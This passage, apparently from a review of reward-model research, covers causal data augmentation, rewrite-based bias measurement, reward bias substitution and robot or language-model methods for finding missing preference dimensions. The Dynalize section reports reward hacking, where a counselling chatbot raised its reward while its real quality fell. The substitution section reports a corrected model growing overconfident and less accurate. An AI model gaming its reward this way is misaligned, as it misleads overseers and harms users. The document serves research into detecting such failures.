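Srivastava and colleagues started with about 60,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They generated roughly ten times as many causal pairs, then kept only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or unsure. The final dataset was about 3.5 times the size of the original.

In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two answers directly, Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. RRM, an earlier method that adds answers written for other questions, reached 82.5%. In the Bradley–Terry version, Crome raised accuracy from 79.1% to 85.5%, though it did worse than RRM on the difficult chat questions. Accuracy fell slightly, from 74.6% to 74.0%, on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, which resemble the training data, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the improvement.

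The researchers also used reWordBench, a test that alters examples in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing, adding quotation marks or inserting irrelevant code. Crome never trained on these changes, but accuracy rose from 60.0% to 72.7% for the model that compares answers directly. When a weaker language model chose the attributes and wrote the edits, accuracy was 67.9%, so the quality of the editor mattered.

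This supports the claim that edits to named causal attributes, together with neutral pairs, can protect against unnamed spurious ones. It doesn't show what happens to a value missing from the list, because the researchers didn't leave out an attribute that people care about and check whether the reward model still rewarded it. Their theoretical analysis assumes that the true reward depends only on the causal attributes and that the edits cover each of them, which rules out a missing value. Under these assumptions and several others, including perfect edits, the error grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes.

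Neutral pairs could even make a missing value harder to find. If all the condolence replies are secular, swapping the question leaves religious framing unvaried, and its weight stays undetermined. But suppose a few pairs contrast a spiritual reply with a secular one, and Crome presents them as tied answers to a question about spreadsheets. A reward model that takes the question into account could learn that religious framing doesn't matter for spreadsheets, but a model that uses one weight for framing in every context would learn that it hardly matters anywhere. That model would also become less uncertain about the weight, so active learning would be less likely to select comparisons about religion for people to judge.

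### What imperfect rewrites do to the estimates

When a language model edits an example, it rarely changes just one attribute. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies how this distorts measurements of what a reward model rewards. The method applies to an existing reward model, so a developer could use it to check whether the model accidentally gives weight to a dimension that the training data never varied.

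One experiment demonstrates the problem with film reviews, using an attribute that shouldn't affect the score, whether the review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote these reviews to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, which makes starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points.

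RATE asks the language model to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original attribute. The review again starts with a vowel, but its typos are still gone, and it again scores −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, the correct answer. Writing R for the score, the estimate for a text that has the attribute is

R(rewritten without it, then with it again) − R(rewritten without it)

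and RATE averages these differences over many texts. As Reber and colleagues added more typos to the reviews that started with vowels, the estimates from single rewrites became increasingly wrong, while those from double rewrites stayed near zero.

RATE provably works under two assumptions. Accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the chosen attribute. The first assumption could easily fail for religious framing. If a model adds warmth when it makes a condolence message spiritual and removes warmth when it makes the message secular, the second rewrite won't cancel the change in warmth. RATE would then count warmth as part of the effect of religion.

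The editor's assumptions about a text can also leave gaps. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) consider a classifier that should judge how helpful a product review is, regardless of whether the reviewer likes the product. A reviewer with a positive tone probably likes the product but may be sarcastic. An editor who assumes the reviewer is sincere writes a negative version. But if the reviewer was being sarcastic about a product they disliked, they would have written in a neutral tone had they liked it, and the editor never produces that version. Mouli and colleagues prove that, in general, training on such edits doesn't make the classifier fully independent of sentiment, as the developer wanted. Similarly, an editor asked for a religious condolence message might write a Christian one every time, so the examples would never vary the religion.

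Stricter editing reduces errors but limits what an editor can change. *DynaCF* (2026) alters surface features with simple substitutions and fixed rules instead of free rewriting by a language model, and it keeps only edited copies that are close enough to the original. For mathematics and code, the copy must preserve key elements such as numbers. Such rules can change formatting safely, but they couldn't turn secular comfort into religious comfort.

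Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models and found that simple comparisons between long and short answers exaggerated the effect of length. One reward model, designed to correct biases in another, had reduced the length bias less than it first appeared, and the correction may have made it penalise complexity.

### When a correction moves the problem

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that side effects like this are a general risk. When a developer reduces a reward model's reliance on one unwanted attribute, training can then exploit another attribute correlated with the first. They demonstrated the effect by training a small Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts while subtracting a length penalty from the reward model's score.

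At the largest penalty, the average reply was 170 tokens long, compared with 204 without a penalty. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, hardly changed. On TriviaQA, which asks open-ended factual questions, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused these shifts. The researchers suggest that it discouraged hedging, which adds length and to which reward models already tend to give lower scores.

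The experiment used one reward model, one starting model and one set of prompts, with four runs per penalty. The researchers didn't directly check whether the trained model's replies scored higher because they sounded more confident. They did measure sycophancy by testing whether the model changed its answers when users questioned them, and found that the penalty had no significant effect.

A simplified model explains why tests of the reward model alone can miss such a shift. Suppose the starting model's replies have normally distributed features with covariance matrix Σ, the reward is a weighted sum with weights c, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then shifts the average features by

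Σc/β

In an invented example, length and confidence both have variance 1 and weight 1 in the reward, and β is 1. Their correlation is −0.5, because longer replies contain more hedging. Training raises both averages by 0.5. If the developer removes the weight on length, training instead lowers average length by 0.5 and raises average confidence by 1. Confidence rises twice as much with the same weight, because the reward for length had also been lowering confidence.

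An audit of the reward model on a fixed dataset would show zero weight on length and an unchanged weight on confidence. It would show the same if length and confidence were uncorrelated in the starting model, in which case removing the reward for length would not affect confidence. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They construct four starting models for which every test on a fixed audit dataset gives identical scores, even if the auditor knows the true reward. After training, the correction succeeds cleanly in one case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, shifts the problem to another attribute in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth, making the replies worse.

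The choice of statistic can also hide the failure. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a length correction that Zeyu Huang and co-authors published in 2025. Across replies to all prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 in five reward models. But training and selection compare replies to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models gave higher rewards to shorter replies after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before it.

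Lamparth and colleagues show that a developer can distinguish the four outcomes by training with both the original and the corrected reward, then comparing the quality and unwanted features of the replies. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to do this. The test also depends on a list of features to measure, so the most it can certify, in their words, is "no substitution within the measured panel".

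Corrections made through training examples can run into the same problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a clinical counselling chatbot with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. As training continued, the reward kept rising but scores on an outside test of counselling fell. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

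The Dynalize method has a language model read 32 replies every five training steps and write penalties for unwanted habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It found 20 such habits in the counselling run, including asking several questions at once. The researchers then added about 15,000 comparisons that favoured replies without these habits to the original 30,000, and retrained the reward model. A chatbot trained on the new reward model still got worse later in training, mostly through different habits. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on test comparisons, at 78.5% and 78.6%. The added comparisons weren't one-attribute edits, so other differences between the replies may have affected the result.

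### Unnamed faults and unnamed values

Dynalize can discover faults that nobody listed, because training makes them common enough to notice. Like ReQueST's search for high-scoring behaviour, it might expose an accidental positive weight on religious framing before deployment, but it would probably miss a weight near zero, because the language model that reads the replies would find no behaviour becoming more common. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects only what appears in the model's output.

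The same asymmetry applies to Crome. Its results on reWordBench are good evidence that a developer doesn't need to name every superficial feature. But each causal edit starts from an attribute chosen in advance, and a tie label discourages the reward model from scoring the two answers differently, even if they differ in something people value. Joshi and He's results on negation are the closest available test of an omitted attribute. They show that editing other attributes can do more harm than good, though the results come from a classifier, where the mechanism is different.

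A language model might list religious comfort as an attribute unaided, since the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" could suggest it. But Crome also shows the model two example answers, and if both are secular, the contrast between them points the model towards warmth or clarity. The sparse autoencoder used by Movva and colleagues could suggest further attributes, but only ones that already vary in the data.

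Even a complete list of attributes wouldn't justify automatic labels for values on which people disagree. A more factual reply is nearly always better, so Crome can reasonably label it as the preferred one, but no such rule exists for religious framing. If Crome labelled the more spiritual reply as better, the reward model would learn to favour prayers for everyone, and the dataset would no longer appear to have a gap. A developer could still use the language model to write the edited pairs, but people, including both religious and secular mourners, would need to label them.

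## Studies in which people are asked what is missing

People who label pairs can only choose between the replies they are given. If they can also edit an output or describe what they wanted from it, they may raise a consideration that nobody had listed. This is easy to study with robots, because a person standing beside a robot arm can change its movement by pushing it.

### Corrections that no known feature explains

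*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup past a person. The arm's objective is a weighted sum of features, which include the cup's height above the table but not the arm's distance from people. If the person pushes the arm away because it is too close, and the push also lowers the cup a little, an ordinary learner concludes that the person wants the cup lower.

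To avoid this mistake, the robot works out the easiest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Someone who wanted the cup lower would push straight down. If she pushed mostly sideways, she worked much harder than that goal required and probably had another one. The robot's confidence that its features explain the push is

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u lists the torques she applied to the arm's k joints, u* lists the smallest torques that would have had the same effect on the known features, and ‖u‖² is the sum of the squared torques. In an invented example, the arm has seven joints and ‖u‖² is 4. The confidence is 7 if ‖u*‖² is 3.5, and 1 if ‖u*‖² is 0.5. The lower the confidence, the less the robot changes its weights.

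Twelve people pushed a real robot arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from a person or the angle of the cup. The researchers calculated the robot's confidence with and without the relevant feature on its list. Confidence was significantly higher when the list included the feature, and close to zero when it didn't. In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot as it learned. When they corrected something outside its list, the robot that tracked its confidence ended up closer to the behaviour they wanted, and they noticed less unwanted learning.

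The robot can therefore detect that something is missing even when nobody has named it, but it can't identify what. A clumsy push could also lower its confidence.

The alarm also depends on the missing feature making someone act. If the arm trains in an empty room, nobody has a reason to push it away from people, and the known features may explain every correction it receives. Similarly, if people choose only between secular replies, warmth and length may explain their choices well. A developer could let people rewrite replies instead. If a mourner replaced a sentence about time healing with a prayer, changes in warmth and length would explain the edit poorly. But the mourner would have to want a prayer enough to write one. Bobu and colleagues told their participants what to correct, so the experiments don't show how often people would notice a problem unprompted.

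### Teaching the robot a new feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) adds a second step, in which a robot whose confidence falls below a threshold asks the person to teach it the missing feature through "feature traces". To teach it about a laptop, for example, the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions.

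A neural network learns to give each position a value between 0 and 1 that falls along every trace. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but compares positions by how strongly they express the feature, not by how good they are. The traces in one experiment averaged 39 positions, and a trace of that length provides 741 pairs to compare. The robot then adds the feature to its list and uses the original push to estimate the feature's weight.

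The researchers tested this on three tasks in which the robot's list lacked one feature. The learned reward was closer to the true one than that of a network trained on full demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces per feature. Their features were far more accurate than those of an untrained network, though all 12 people had technical backgrounds.

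The researchers had again told people which features to teach. They say they have not yet tested whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, and that an abstract feature such as comfort may be hard to demonstrate. The robot's measurements must also contain the relevant information. Even when it was present, the network had trouble learning from positions and orientations together because of accidental correlations between them.

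A longer paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), adds a version that doesn't require a correction first. The person teaches every feature separately, then demonstrates the whole task. A developer could do this before deployment, but nothing signals that a feature is missing, so the person has to know at the start which features the robot needs.

### Finding the features that demonstrations neglected

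Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but pass the laptop at a different distance each time. Perhaps they don't care about the laptop, or couldn't attend to everything at once. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try to identify features like distance from the laptop and ask about them, starting from a list of candidates.

1. The robot calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
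2. It compares this variance with the variance in simulated demonstrations, some by demonstrators who pursue the feature and some by demonstrators who ignore it.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable set of neglected features.
4. It names these features, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.
5. It fits a reward to all the demonstrations, treating the original ones as evidence mainly about the other features and the new ones as evidence mainly about the features it named.

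In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup across a table. The true reward depended on the cup's distance from a laptop and from a person, its height above the table and its angle. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more on request. When the demonstrator ignored one feature, the method recovered the reward better than requests about randomly chosen features did. It also did better when the demonstrator ignored two, though how much better depended on the pair. Adding four irrelevant objects, such as an apple and a fork, did little harm because a language model (GPT-5.2) first removed them from the list.

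Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed its current behaviour first, or named the feature it was uncertain about. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward rose by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature, and fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its behaviour.

The named feature was always the right one, so the study tested the request and not the detection of a missing feature. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the last step, weighting the demonstrations. When the researchers gave all the demonstrations equal attention weights, the reward fell by 0.017 even with the feature named. When they applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant.

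The researchers reminded participants of all four objectives before each condition, but those who watched the robot's behaviour still often misidentified the feature it had neglected. Spotting a neglected consideration that isn't on any list is presumably harder.

### When a constant feature looks well taught

The method treats low variance as a sign that the demonstrator attended to a feature. But a feature also has low variance if the setting never let it vary. Merker and colleagues mention in their introduction that features may stay constant in training, yet their rule could mark such a feature as well taught.

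Low variance is informative only if the demonstrator had other options. Someone who always stays 30 centimetres from a laptop, when many routes pass closer, has shown a preference. If the laptop sits in a far corner and every route is about equally distant from it, the same low variance reveals nothing. In the paper's model, the probability of a demonstration τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

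where φᵢ is the value of feature i, θᵢ is its weight and βᵢ is the attention the demonstrator gives it. To turn this into a probability, one divides by the total over all available routes. If φᵢ is the same on every route, its contribution cancels, as the lava weight did in inverse reward design.

The simulated demonstrations are meant to show how much variance to expect. For every subset of the features, the researchers simulate a demonstrator who pursues those features and ignores the rest. They repeatedly draw ten demonstrations from each demonstrator and record the variance of each feature. Whether this prevents the mistake depends on how closely the simulation matches the setting in which people taught the robot.

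Suppose the simulated laptop moves around, and the variance falls below 0.01 in 30% of the draws from demonstrators who attend to the laptop and in 2% of those from demonstrators who ignore it. The real laptop never left its corner, so the variance in the real demonstrations is also below 0.01. If the robot started with even odds, it now assigns a 94% probability that the person attended to the laptop, so it doesn't ask about it.

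If the simulated laptop stays in the same corner, nearly every draw falls below 0.01 whether or not the demonstrator attends to it. The probability stays at 50%, so the robot no longer mistakes a constant feature for a well-taught one. But the variance also gives it no reason to ask about the feature.

A developer could check whether each feature varies when simulated demonstrators ignore it. If a feature hardly varies even then, the setting is probably holding it constant, and the developer should move the laptop before collecting more demonstrations. The published experiments don't cover this case, because they created each neglected feature by setting a simulated demonstrator's attention to it to zero, which lets the feature vary as much as the routes allow.

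Pooling demonstrations from different people could cause the opposite error. When the robot said it was uncertain about the laptop, the standard deviation of participants' average scores for laptop distance rose to 0.137, from 0.062 without guidance. Merker and colleagues attribute this to participants interpreting the request in two ways, with some demonstrating a safe working distance and others keeping the arm as far away as possible. Both groups were attending to the laptop, but a variance rule applied to their pooled demonstrations might misclassify it as neglected. People who disagree about religious framing would produce a similar spread.

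The method also can't produce a question about a feature that isn't on the candidate list, and the language model can remove features that matter from that list. The prompt instructs the model to judge which features a typical person would consider necessary and to reject any whose effect is unclear. That is sensible for an apple on a table, but for condolence messages the model might remove religious framing, which matters a great deal to some people and very little to others.

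### Turning the diagnosis into questions

A person who struggled to demonstrate a feature once may struggle again. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, therefore have the robot show two movements and ask which is better. The robot first uses the demonstrations to estimate a posterior over the weights and approximates it with a normal distribution. It then edits this distribution according to the earlier diagnosis:

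- For well-taught features, it keeps the estimates and their uncertainty.
- For neglected features, it discards what the demonstrations seemed to show and treats all weights as equally plausible before asking any questions.
- For features that GPT-5.2 considers irrelevant, it sets the average weight to zero. It asks GPT-5.2 about each feature ten times and holds the weight closer to zero when more of the answers agree.

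The robot uses the result as its prior when choosing questions. It selects pairs of movements by mutual information, which now favours pairs that differ on the neglected features because the weights on those features are the most uncertain. It can also explain each question by naming the neglected features and asking the person to focus on them.

The researchers simulated two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. Each scene had four relevant and four irrelevant features. They left out each relevant feature alone and then each pair, giving 20 cases across the two scenes. Compared with standard active learning that started from the unedited posterior, the new prior improved the reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both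 the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at that person. Setting only the irrelevant weights near zero helped less, so much of the gain came from discarding misleading evidence about the neglected features.

When the robot misdiagnosed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and began with a worse reward. A constant feature wrongly classed as well taught might cause less trouble here than in the earlier method. If the robot's calculation accounts for the fact that no available route varied the feature, the posterior stays wide and the robot may still ask about it. Explanations would remove this safeguard, because the robot then assumes that answers depend only on the features it has named, so a pair that differed only on another feature would have no expected value.

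In simulation with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but the reward later got worse as the robot learned more about that feature and nothing about how to balance it against the others.

In a study of 12 people, the new prior and the explanations each significantly improved the reward after ten questions, and combining them worked best. Explanations also reduced people's reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But some participants disliked having to focus on one feature when they wanted to balance several. The study used simulated demonstrations and gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so it shows that people can answer such questions well once the robot has the right questions to ask.

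### Open-ended questions from a language model

A language model can ask about a consideration without first finding it in a dataset or on a list. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes. Depending on the condition, it asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for the person to judge. It was instructed to address something new with each question. It then used the transcript to predict the person's answers to new cases.

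The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which online articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text should count as valid email addresses. In most comparisons, the interviews led to better predictions than descriptions people wrote themselves. Interviews with yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, though the study was too small to establish this for the moral question. For articles, the interviews also did significantly better than having people label existing examples, especially when the questions were open-ended.

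Participants rated how far the chatbot had raised issues they "hadn't previously considered". The ratings were higher for email addresses and stealing bread than for articles, probably because the edge cases in those subjects are less obvious. The ratings are impressions, not counts of new considerations, but they suggest that the questions did more than collect opinions people already had in mind.

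People overestimated how well their own written descriptions covered the important issues. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated coverage at 5.3 for articles and 5.4 for stealing bread. After seeing the test cases, they lowered these ratings to 3.9 and 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

A question might also create the preference it was meant to reveal. Li and colleagues compared the final judgements of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written descriptions, and found no sign that the interviews had shifted them. That is reassuring for these subjects, but a bereaved person might react more strongly to a question about faith.

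Later studies also found that questions bring out preferences people wouldn't otherwise express. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), nine participants said that a coding assistant's design questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of. Its users made about three times as many design decisions as users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes a system that places questions and alternatives inside an interface as a model generates it. Over 36 sessions, people acted on 139 of 330 prompts and expressed most of their preferences in response to a prompt. More prompts didn't consistently increase engagement, and the content of the prompts mattered more to people than their number.

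A model can also waste its questions. In a sample conversation about films in *Beyond expert users* (2026), 14 of GPT-5.2's 20 questions were about requirements the user had already stated. In another conversation, the model stopped asking after the user said they were flexible about most remaining attributes, though several were still open. Similarly, a model might never ask a mourner about religion if they said that any kind of comfort would do.

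People's answers to GATE's questions can show whether an unvaried dimension matters, which labels alone can't. But each interview covers one person's preferences, and the study didn't compare the interviews with a preference dataset. A consideration that is new to the person isn't necessarily one the data never varied, and the data may never vary something the person takes for granted. A developer would need to turn the answers into named dimensions and check whether the replies in the dataset differed on each one.

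### Dimensions built from people's reasons

Some studies derive value dimensions from the reasons people give for their choices. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 95 people explained why they preferred one AI advisor to others. Claude Opus 5.5 read all the explanations and listed 14 reasons. Three language models then matched the explanations to these reasons and agreed almost perfectly. The most common reason, which 31 people gave, was that the advisor matched their own views.

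Every explanation fitted at least one of the 14 reasons. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the model built the list from the same explanations. An explanation also counts as fitting if it gives one reason that is on the list and another that is not. A better test would be to collect explanations from new people and count the reasons that are missing from the list.

People who compare two secular condolence messages have little reason to mention faith when explaining their choice. The annotators' explanations in Community Alignment have the same limit.

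Showing people different kinds of reply can help reveal what a model's default replies lack. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) lists 25 common reasons people gave for liking AI responses on political issues, and reports how often each occurred for a model's default responses, for balanced ones and for ones that took a single side. If people often praised the balanced responses for something they rarely mentioned about the default ones, the defaults might lack it. But a list of common reasons may omit a value that only a few people hold, and the study's instructions for classifying feedback don't allow reasons to be added. The coding instructions in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* likewise allow only values specified in advance. Fixed lists make counts comparable, but a developer looking for gaps also needs a category for feedback that doesn't fit the list.

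It is also risky to assume that people don't care about what they don't mention. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, ask people which features mattered in a choice and treat the rest as irrelevant to it. If someone chooses one of two mushrooms for its colour and shape, the method swaps the mushrooms' weights and adds the new pair to the training data with the same label.

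The swap does no harm to an unvaried dimension, because if both condolence messages are secular, swapping their religious framing changes nothing. Peng and colleagues chose the swap because it was more cautious than another version they describe, which gives an unmentioned feature any possible value. That version could turn one of the secular messages into a prayer and keep the old label, which would teach the reward model that religious framing doesn't matter.

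Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose method builds dimensions from reasons that a language model writes, also tested whether people could correct the results. In two experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, with each person making 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw the model's guesses about three dimensions, such as how much they liked emotional depth, and could remove or change them.

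The ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people remove wrong guesses added another 4.5 points for dilemmas. It didn't improve accuracy for films, but people still clearly preferred the resulting descriptions of their taste. People's approval of a description is therefore poor evidence that it is accurate, let alone complete. Participants could only respond to the dimensions they saw, so an empty box for anything missing from the model would have made the experiment a better test for gaps.

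### How to measure completeness

One way to test a list of dimensions is to see whether other features improve predictions. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) did this for people's ratings of AI responses. Which model wrote a response and where it appeared explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding measures of seven qualities, including relevance and coherence, raised this to 22.6%. Adding only a set of features that the study had not elicited from people raised it from 19.5% to 23.1%, and adding both sets raised it to 25.6%. The seven qualities therefore left out quite a lot that helps predict ratings. But like other tests of fit, this one can't reveal a dimension that never varied in the data.

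The share of variance that a list captures is also a poor guide to whether the list is complete. Wojtowicz and colleagues' ten named dimensions for films captured less than half as much variance as the best ten directions, which didn't need to have names. For dilemmas, the figure was 58%. But the named dimensions predicted people's choices at least as well, so much of the variance they missed probably didn't matter to people. A list that misses little variance could still miss something important.

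The fall in coverage ratings that Li and colleagues found suggests a more useful measure. A developer could ask people how well a list covers what they care about, show them a much wider range of replies, and ask again. A large fall would suggest that the list leaves something out, and people could say what had changed their minds. The replies would have to come from somewhere other than the original chatbot. Li and colleagues wrote the test cases for bread and email addresses themselves, so those cases could reveal only omissions they had thought of.

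Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals appear in both of two separate samples, and a developer could estimate the number of considerations in the same way. Suppose one group of mourners names 20 considerations, another names 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 25 / 10 = 50. Together the groups have named 35, so about 15 are missing from both lists. The calculation assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a consideration more likely to appear on the other. If both groups had read only secular replies, or the same language model had interviewed them, they would tend to overlook the same things and the estimate would be too low.

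Researchers could run a more direct test by adapting the one suggested earlier for active learning. They could remove from a dataset every reply that offers spiritual reflections, then ask people or a language model what the remaining replies lack. Repeating this with other dimensions would show what share of the hidden dimensions each method recovers. None of these studies did this. The Merker experiments hid preferences about features that stayed on the robot's candidate list, and *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* removed a feature from the robot's list but told people what it was.
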